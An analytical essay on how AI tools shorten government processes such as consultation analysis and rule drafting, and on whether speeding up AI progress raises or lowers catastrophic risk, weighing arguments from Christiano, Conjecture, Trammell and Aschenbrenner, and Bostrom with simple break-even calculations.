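British ministries run about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read every response and sort them by theme, which can take months. A government team has built Consult, a tool that finds recurring themes with a language model and then assigns each response to them. Officials approve the list of themes and check the sorting.

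In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult, an AI tool that assigns themes to consultation responses, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. They work for the team that built it. Reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses and typically needed 23 seconds to check one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Consult scored 0.76 against the reviewers, while two people working separately had scored 0.81 against each other in an earlier test. But the reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

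Consult often missed points that weren't on the list of themes. Reviewers marked nearly 800 responses as raising something "other", while the tool marked 47. Agreeing on the list was also slow. Each round of revision was as hard as the last, and Makinson and colleagues concluded that this step wouldn't work on a larger scale.

Consult did better on a bigger job. The UK government reports in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government says Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favors Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching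 a particular one. On the fairer measure, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, still higher than the 0.74 they scored against each other.

If sorting the responses by hand would have taken three months and the reform takes three years from first question to new law, the tool shortens the reform by about 8%. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* gives the response period as 27 February to 23 April 2025, or eight weeks. The commission published its final report in July, and the British and Welsh governments still had to respond and consult again on proposals that might need new laws.

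The Scottish consultation shows the same thing on a smaller scale, as sorting the responses no longer determined how long the process took. The consultation closed on 14 February 2025, and Makinson and colleagues had finished their evaluation by 20 March. In May, the UK government said the Scottish response would appear before the end of June.

Horton (2026), *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reports that the Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, has also cut processing from months to hours with its own tool. The UK government's published evaluation, which included a blind comparison with human analysis and a live pilot, found the tool accurate. According to Computer Weekly, several language models vote on each response, and it gets a theme only if most of them agree. As with safety tests, voting helps less if the models tend to make the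 same mistakes.

The public has AI tools too. One British company uses AI to write objections to planning applications for about £45. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG, 2026) describes a pilot, run for the ministry responsible for planning, in which AI helps councils sort responses to their local plans. If AI writes more of the responses and AI sorts them, officials may have as much to consider as before and know less about how many people care. Fake comments were already a problem without AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the American communications regulator in 2017 about internet rules were fake.

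### Drafting rules and laws

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to write regulations. The department's top lawyer told colleagues, "We want good enough." Officials expected a draft in about 20 minutes and a text ready for White House review 30 days after the idea for a rule.

The sixteen rules that the Government Accountability Office studied took four years on average, and about 41 months of that went to things other than legally required steps and White House review. If those months were all drafting, tools that made drafting ten times faster would cut the total to 11 months. But some of the time went to preparing evidence for the courts and to shifting priorities. If tools can speed up only half of the 41 months, the total is about 30 months. A "good enough" rule takes even longer if a judge strikes it down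 after a year, because the agency has to start again.

In July 2025 the Washington Post described an AI tool that President Trump's cost-cutting unit had built to pick out regulations for repeal. The tool went through more than 1,000 sections of housing rules in under two weeks, but an employee at the housing department said it had misread the law in several places. Agencies must also generally go through the same notice and comment to repeal a rule as to make one, so picking out rules faster doesn't remove that wait.

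The United Arab Emirates announced an office in April 2025 that would use AI to draft and revise laws, and officials said it could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. By Amdahl's law, that forecast can hold only if the steps nobody can shorten take up no more than 30% of the time lawmaking takes now. This condition is easier to meet in a country whose laws don't need the agreement of an elected parliament.

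In 2023, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft a law on stolen water meters, and told his colleagues only after the council had passed it unanimously. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent. Drafting took seconds, but the law still needed a vote, and the councillors evidently wanted to know what they were voting on.

### Helping people agree

If bargaining is the slow step, better drafting helps only a little. In a study published in *Science* in October 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested whether an AI system called the Habermas Machine could help small groups agree on political questions. Each member wrote an opinion, and the system wrote several possible group statements and predicted how each member would rank them. Members ranked the best ones and criticised the winner, and the system then wrote a revised statement.

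More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, and groups tended to move closer together over the discussion. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who weren't professional negotiators. The system couldn't check facts or keep a discussion on its subject. It also ran on a language model much weaker than those of 2026, so a new version would probably write better statements, but participants would still have nothing to lose by agreeing.

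In early 2025, about 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county spent a month proposing ideas for the area's future and voting on them. AI software from Google then summarised more than a million votes. It found many ideas that most voters supported, but officials still had to decide what to pay for.

Negotiation between AI agents is quicker still. In 2025 researchers at MIT ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Diplomats often hide facts that would help both sides, because revealing them weakens their own position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two AI delegates could share such facts, agree on a deal, and forget everything except the deal. Each government would have to trust the other's delegate to forget, and checking that is a verification problem like the ones that delayed arms control.

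### Why some steps stay slow

Legal notice is slow on purpose. Local Government Lawyer's *Claimant fails in judicial review over SEND review consultation* sets out the four tests, known as the Gunning principles, that English courts apply to public consultations. The authority must consult while its proposals can still change, give enough reasons, allow adequate time to respond, and conscientiously take the answers into account. An AI tool that reads faster doesn't shorten the time people need to hear about a proposal, talk to neighbours and write a response. Parliament could shorten the period because residents with AI tools could respond sooner, but this would disadvantage residents without them.

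Officials must take consultation answers into account, which limits how much of the reading they can hand over to AI. The Consultation Institute, which advises public bodies, warns that an assessment of a policy's effect on equality may fail the legal standard if AI has left undetected errors in it. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, discussed in a lecture where judicial review is suited to scrutinising AI in government and where it is not yet. Until courts settle these questions, a cautious official has a reason to read more of the answers than the tool requires.

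People have to give consent themselves. An AI system might predict a referendum result accurately, but people would still have to vote. A government could hold an election sooner where its constitution allows, but parties would need time to choose candidates and voters would need time to hear them.

States come to trust one another partly by watching each other's behavior over time. AI could read satellite images or inspectors' reports in minutes, but a five-year record of compliance would still take five years to build. AI may help diplomacy most by improving monitoring, which can reduce how much trust a treaty needs.

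The time a decision needs to gain legitimacy is the hardest to estimate. People often accept a decision they dislike because they had a fair chance to oppose it, and a government that decides in a week may spend the next two years defending the result. But people do accept quick decisions when they agree on the danger, as with crisis laws. So the time needed isn't fixed, and AI tools that help people understand a dispute could shorten it somewhat.

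| Step | What AI tools can do | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting public responses | cut months to hours or days | people checking the themes |
| Drafting a rule | produce a text in minutes | evidence that will survive in court |
| Notice and comment | help people write responses | time the law allows |
| Votes and elections | brief voters and legislators | fixed dates, and campaigns |
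| Treaty talks | suggest deals and check data | trust, and decisions by leaders |

### Will the tools arrive in time?

AI tools can make the timing of a calendar-bound process depend partly on AI progress. Suppose a 24-month process starts on a fixed date, and tools that cut the remaining time to 37% of its original length arrive in month 12. The last 12 months shrink to 4.4, so the process ends in month 16.4. If AI progress comes three months earlier, the tools arrive in month 9 and the last 15 months shrink to 5.6, so the process ends in month 14.6, almost two months sooner.

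The responsiveness is 0.63, meaning that the tools remove 63% of the remaining time. This assumes that the fixed steps are spread evenly through the process. Fixed steps such as notice periods and votes mostly come late, so the responsiveness would be lower for a process near its end. It is 0 if the process finishes before the tools arrive.

It is also 0 if officials can't start using the tools until a fixed date, such as the start of a new budget. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants on sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. They recommend that governments relax the rules now, agree on confidentiality with the AI companies, and train staff before they urgently need the help. As with firms, buying the software isn't enough. Xavier argues that public bodies must also change their routines and how they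 assign responsibility.

Officials can adopt an AI tool fairly quickly, but it can go out of date just as quickly. In Britain, a government-built assistant called Redbox helped 5,330 officials at its peak. The government then stopped developing it because technology companies had begun to offer secure assistants of their own.

The order in which helpful tools and dangerous models arrive matters more than either date. A model that can find weaknesses in a rule can probably also help a company get around it, and the models that write software repairs are similar to those that find flaws to attack. Suppose a model good enough to help regulators arrives in month 24, they need 9 months to approve it and learn to use it, and a dangerous model arrives in month 36. The regulators then have three months of help before the dangerous model arrives. If AI progress runs 1.5 times as fast, the helpful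 model arrives in month 16 and the dangerous one in month 24, but the regulators still need 9 months and aren't ready until month 25.

A one-off shift would leave them the same three months. Regulators who had prepared in advance to adopt new models could also keep up with the faster pace, since they would only need to switch models.

### Which decisions can wait for better AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a sceptical argument against working now on problems that later AI systems might be far better at solving. Either superintelligent AI is dangerous and takes over, in which case nothing else matters, or it does what people want and can solve the remaining problems. On this view, the only job today is to make sure that AI does what people want.

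They accept part of this. They see little point in searching by hand for new medicines if AI will soon do it much faster, and they would leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later. But they think other decisions can't wait, for several reasons.

| Decision | Can it wait? | Why, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Finding drug candidates | yes | AI will soon swamp today's efforts |
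| Preparing for nanotechnology | mostly | it will probably come late, though some people should build expertise |
| Stopping a small group from seizing power with AI | no | weaker AI may be enough, and the group would then control the stronger AI |
| Norms for autonomous weapons and outer space | no | governments are setting precedents now |
| Choosing leaders and training officials | no | terms of office and training last years |
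| Agreement between rivals to share power | no | the winner will have no reason to agree afterwards |
| Sending probes to other stars | yes, if governments first agree to postpone the launches | delay would give AI time to help with the decision |

The argument for a deal between rivals depends on neither knowing who will win. If the United States and China each think they might lose a race to superintelligence, both may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one has won, it has nothing to gain from such a deal. This is a good reason to negotiate early, but the deal also has to bind the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard, and suggest that AI could help. If enforcing the deal takes AI that doesn't exist yet, governments may not be able to make the deal before they know who will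 win.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case is stronger for leaders and officials. A minister who takes office in 2027 may still be in office in 2030, and will understand AI advice better after working with it for years. Better AI in 2029 can't supply those years of experience. They also expect treaties and new institutions to take years even with superintelligent help, but offer little evidence for this. Whether they are right depends on how much of the time a treaty takes goes to steps that AI can't shorten, and nobody has measured that.

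Under a one-off shift, decisions that can wait for better AI lose no time, but preparation that has to come first, such as training officials, can lose as much time as AI gains.

Preparing now can let AI help with a problem sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data and defining the questions precisely, so that AI can start work as soon as it's able to. They think that during very rapid progress, getting help even a few months earlier could mean having it before the problem arrives. A safety regulator, for example, could start today by keeping its accident records in a form that AI can search.

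## Is a uniform speedup nearly harmless or costly?

A one-off shift of a few months probably does a little harm, and a faster pace of AI progress does more. The harm occurs because some preparation doesn't speed up along with AI. A speedup also shortens the world's exposure to other dangers and brings the benefits of advanced AI sooner. The balance depends mostly on how much a year of preparation is worth and on whether future generations count.

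### The exchange of 2023

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The method made chatbots more useful, so critics blamed it for speeding up AI. In early 2023 Christiano replied that others would soon have developed it anyway and that simpler techniques worked nearly as well. He added that avoiding it would have left people underestimating AI for longer, slowing progress at first but making later change more abrupt.

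Conjecture, a London company working on AI safety, answered him in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that a small step early on an exponential curve can bring dangerous AI much closer, and that small steps would add up if every safety researcher excused them. Conjecture also thought people find arguments for capabilities research too easily because it brings money and prestige, so the case for it should be "overwhelming".

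The first argument has a mathematical flaw, which commenters soon pointed out. The "small" step in Conjecture's graph was worth a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe. If capability grows exponentially, doubling every year, a sudden doubling brings every later level forward by one year, and that year doesn't grow. Conjecture replied that the graph only illustrated compounding, and gave the example of an extra $2 billion of investment that grows 20% a year to about $12 billion after ten years. But if all other investment grows at the same rate, the extra money still brings progress forward by the same number of months.

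The two sides also disagreed about capability overhangs, which are abilities that existing models would show if someone found the right way to use them. Christiano thought it was good to uncover them early because this avoids a sudden jump later. Conjecture saw no clear line between uncovering an ability and creating one. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to reason in steps. Players of a text game called AI Dungeon had known the trick for a few years before it spread, and Conjecture thought this delay had slowed the field drastically. Christiano doubted that the idea came from the game. He thought it became popular when models became good enough to use it, and that the delay had almost no effect.

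### Time now and time later

Christiano's main reply was that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. If AI looks a year more advanced today, dangerous AI may arrive only half a year earlier, because companies still need time to raise money, build computers and train staff.

Suppose AI was due to reach its present level in year 1 and a dangerous level in year 11. After the speedup, it reaches the present level in year 0 and the dangerous level in year 10.5. People lose a year before the present level and gain half a year after it. If years after that point are worth twice as much as years before it, the gain offsets the loss. Christiano thought later years were worth more, because governments and companies prepare harder as a danger gets closer and safety researchers can study better systems.

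He concluded that faster progress had probably been good on balance until around GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and had been bad since. He thought that if researchers had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018 and then advanced more slowly, leaving the world more time to respond. He said he might later decide that even the progress of 2023 had been beneficial, if really good safety work turned out to need better models.

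Conjecture agreed that faster progress had become harmful, but put the turning point at GPT-2, a year earlier. It also objected that Christiano treated the path of AI research as fixed. Without the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3, researchers might have favoured smaller systems that each solve part of a problem, which Conjecture considered safer. If so, a speedup can also change what kind of AI people build, which a calculation in months leaves out.

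Some evidence suggests that lost time is not regained. A commenter described preliminary, unpublished work at AI Impacts, a research group, on past trends in AI and other technologies. In that work, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of later progress. If AI behaves the same way, the half year is never regained, and the speedup is an ordinary one-off shift.

Even then, losing an early year may do little harm to work that becomes useful only once good models exist, such as testing them. But it does harm preparation that runs on calendar time, such as a stockpile or a law with a fixed date, because the months lost are the last ones before the danger, when the preparation would have been most complete.

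Regulation may be a mixed case. One participant in a discussion of ChatGPT's release suggested that hype prompts regulation, but that regulation then moves at its own pace, more so than research does. As with public alarm, an early product gives regulators more time to respond only if dangerous AI doesn't also come early.

### How much of the preparation is safety research?

In the same thread, Christiano estimated how much harm safety researchers do by speeding up capabilities as a side effect. He multiplied three numbers.

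| Term | Meaning | Christiano's guess |
|---|---|---|
| A | safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers | 1% to 10% |
| B | how much they speed up capabilities, compared with working on capabilities directly | 10% |
| C | harm of bringing capabilities forward a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward a month | 10 |

If A is 1%, a month of safety work brings capabilities forward by a thousandth of a month. Multiplying by C makes the harm 1% of the benefit, or 10% if A is 10%. Christiano noted that capabilities research is less than 30% of what shortens the time to advanced AI, and that chips and product experience account for much of the rest, so his estimate was nearer 1%. He thought avoiding every safety topic with side effects would do far more harm, since it would rule out perhaps 30% of topics. Because A covers all safety researchers, the estimate already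 includes the small steps that Conjecture worried would add up.

He expected most disagreement to be about B. If safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as capabilities researchers do, the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit. Some people put B as high as 10 for good alignment work, in which case the harm could exceed the benefit.

C matters more for a uniform speedup. Christiano set it at 10 because he assumed that safety research is only about a tenth of what makes AI safer, and that the rest is the wider world's preparation. So a project that brings capabilities and safety research forward by a month each does ten units of harm and one of good. A uniform speedup therefore looks harmful on this estimate, even though most safety projects look harmless.

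This conclusion needs one correction, because C counts the other nine-tenths of preparation as lost even though some of it responds to AI progress. If safety research follows a shift fully and the other nine-tenths follow it by half on average, 45% of all preparation does not follow. That share falls to 9% if they follow it by 90%. Christiano called a C of 10 a conservative guess, meaning that it probably overstated the harm in 2023, but he also expected C to rise as the world did more to prepare, and the world has done much more since then.

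### State risk and step risk

One commenter asked why anyone should fear a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI if the world without AI faces an 11% chance from nuclear war, engineered diseases and social collapse. The answer depends on the period the 11% covers, since it works out to about 0.12% a year over a century but nearly 1.2% a year over a decade.

Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up over time, from step risks (also called transition risks), which come with a single event. If the arrival of advanced AI goes well, it might remove many state risks, so an earlier arrival would mean fewer years of exposure to them.

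A second downside of waiting, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), is that it leaves humanity exposed to step risks from other technologies. The calculation below counts both downsides as a yearly background risk.

Let P be the probability that the arrival of advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Let p be the number of percentage points by which a year of preparation lowers P, and d the yearly risk of a catastrophe that safe advanced AI would have prevented. If AI arrives a year early and preparation has responsiveness r, the share of a shift that it follows, people lose 1 − r years of preparation. Transition risk rises by (1 − r)p. In exchange, the world avoids a year of background risk. That helps only if the transition then goes well, so it is worth d(1 − P). A one-off shift costs more than it saves when

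(1 − r)p > d(1 − P).

If P = 10%, p = 1 point and d = 0.1%, the right-hand side is 0.09 points, so the shift is harmful once more than 9% of preparation fails to follow. These numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them.

| P | p, per year | d, per year | Shift is costly once this much preparation fails to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10% | 3 points | 0.1% | 3% |
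| 10% | 0.1 points | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10% | 1 point | 0.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 1 point | 1.2% | never |
| 50% | 5 points | 0.1% | 1% |

The last row shows why people who think AI is very dangerous but that preparation works object to even small shifts. Someone who thinks preparation achieves little should hardly mind them, however high P is. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. At that rate, the threshold in the first row falls to about 0.01%, so any reason to hurry has to come from dangers that people create.

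A short shift does little harm in absolute terms. With the numbers in the first row, and if half of preparation speeds up along with AI progress, a three-month shift raises the total chance of catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points.

A faster pace changes both sides of the inequality. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that state risk may be unusually high just before superintelligence, because weaker AI could help people make biological weapons and great powers may be more likely to fight. A faster pace shortens this dangerous period, while a one-off shift only moves it earlier.

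Suppose advanced AI is due in twelve years, and the background risk is 0.1% a year for the first eight and 1% a year for the last four. At 1.5 times the pace, AI arrives in year 8 and total exposure falls from 4.8 percentage points to 3.2. A one-off shift of four years also brings AI to year 8, but reduces exposure by only 0.4 points. With P and p as before, the faster pace does net harm once about 36% of preparation fails to keep up, compared with 9% for the shift. But a milestone-triggered response that keeps up fully with the shift keeps up only partly with the faster pace. If its trigger comes halfway to the danger, the response moves earlier by only half as much as the danger does.

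### Models in which speed is safer

Some of the more general models that economists have built support faster progress. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each level and less total risk. If technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that rushing through the dangerous stage must fail if the peak of risk is high enough. But within the model, a higher peak is a reason to hurry, so the objection works only if hurrying makes the peak higher, which happens when safeguards lag behind.

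Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that their result requires every determinant of risk to speed up together, and they give a counterexample in which safety depends on the date. The yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, with k below 1, the yearly risk added up over all time is 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.5 the total is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of lasting survival. At k = 0.8 it is 5, and the chance is under 1%. At k = 1 or more, catastrophe is certain. A uniform speedup of AI partly resembles this extreme case, in which preparation runs entirely on calendar time.

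In their second model, a planner sets policy by weighing consumption against safety. As society gets richer, it becomes willing to give up more consumption for safety, so faster growth brings the safer period forward. The planner reacts immediately, unlike any real legislature. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if speed is itself dangerous. A lag of several years is a policy failure in this sense, though probably not always an extreme one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) covers a case in which nobody reduces the risks of transformative AI and faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction.

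For step risks, the effect of a speedup depends mainly on whether it changes the danger of each step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat a risky new technology as an experiment. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running them all sooner doesn't change the total risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a later version of the paper, which adds that total risk rises if the danger grows more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. In that case, a faster pace would be harmful, though a one-off shift would not. But the fixed-risk assumption implies that preparation can't make an experiment safer, while the argument for AI safety work assumes that it can.

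The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different problem in 2024. Advancing all progress by a year would make every later generation a year better off, but that gain may vanish if the speedup also brings humanity's end forward by a year.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. He describes a model by Binder (2021) in which it is best to deploy when the proportional gain in safety from waiting equals the background risk. This is the break-even condition above with r = 0. If transition risk falls by a tenth each year and background risk is 0.1%, people should wait until P is about 1%.

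Bostrom's own calculation allows far more risk, because an individual's main background risk is dying in the ordinary way. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which means a 2.5% risk of death each year, and that superintelligence could raise that average to about 1,400 years. On those numbers, building it immediately beats never building it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Under the same assumptions, with P at 10%, a one-off shift leaves people alive today worse off only if the preparation it removes would have cut P by more than about 2.2 points for each year lost. With p at 1 point, they would always gain from the shift.

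The possible benefits are large enough to matter even without such long lives. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI ended almost all deaths as soon as it arrived, getting it three months earlier would prevent about 15 million deaths. In a world of 8 billion, the tenth of a percentage point of extra risk would cause about 8 million deaths on average, so the shift looks worthwhile if we count only people now alive.

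But benefits also lag behind AI. Bostrom notes that new medicines have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world. If treatments arrive earlier by only half as much as AI does, the shift saves about 7 million people, and its benefits and harms roughly cancel. If future generations count, extinction is a much greater loss than 8 billion deaths, and the shift is clearly harmful on these numbers.

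Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast progress until AI systems are capable enough to deploy as superintelligence, and slower progress after that. Researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with safety work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, perhaps another year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, he therefore favours a short pause at that stage, of months or a few years.

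The pause in the second half of that advice is essential, but nobody can guarantee it. Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead, but that lead is a few months. A speedup may on balance benefit people alive today if a pause follows, but without the pause it gives up the time he considers most valuable.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, although Bostrom's earlier work helped establish concern for future generations. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and that most people would reject even a small chance of extinction in exchange for a very long life. Bostrom says that his results don't imply any particular policy, but Häggström answers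 that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. The consent objection applies to any deliberate speedup, including a small one that the formula favours, but it doesn't help a safety researcher weigh an accidental one.

### An extra year or two

Häggström also criticised an essay that Dario Amodei published earlier in 2026, which ended "We have no time to lose". In September, Amodei called for a slower pace to gain the industry "an extra year or two", and Altman and Musk supported him. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down.

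The break-even gives a rough value for such a delay. If transition risk (P) is 10%, each year of preparation cuts it by 1 point (p), and background risk (d) is 0.1% a year, then two more years with all preparation continuing at its old rate would cut transition risk by 2 points and add about 0.2 points of background risk. If the slowdown also delays half of the preparation, because safety research slows or politicians lose interest, the net gain falls from 1.8 points to 0.8. A company therefore gets more from the delay if it stops training larger models but keeps its safety staff and computers busy than if it slows everything.

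Christiano and Bostrom both think time is worth more when advanced systems are close or already exist than it is now. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. He also worries that work may move to less careful countries or to the military, and that hardware and algorithms may keep improving, leaving a hardware overhang that makes later progress more explosive.

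Forethought's estimates suggest that delay helps only up to a point. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If AI doesn't take over, it values the 2035 future 30 to 50% above the 2027 one, mainly because a very early arrival raises the risk that a few people seize power, and 55 to 90% above the 2045 one, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. Forethought describes the work as a rough note in which it has limited confidence. The futures it compares may also differ in how hard AI progress is, which a deliberate delay would not change. But if advanced AI is due within a few years, the estimates support Amodei's extra year or two and count against a speedup of the same length.

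Grace lists many cases in which people held back valuable technology out of concern for safety or ethics, though opponents of a slowdown often say this can't be done. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that long delays are possible and can lead to a great many deaths.
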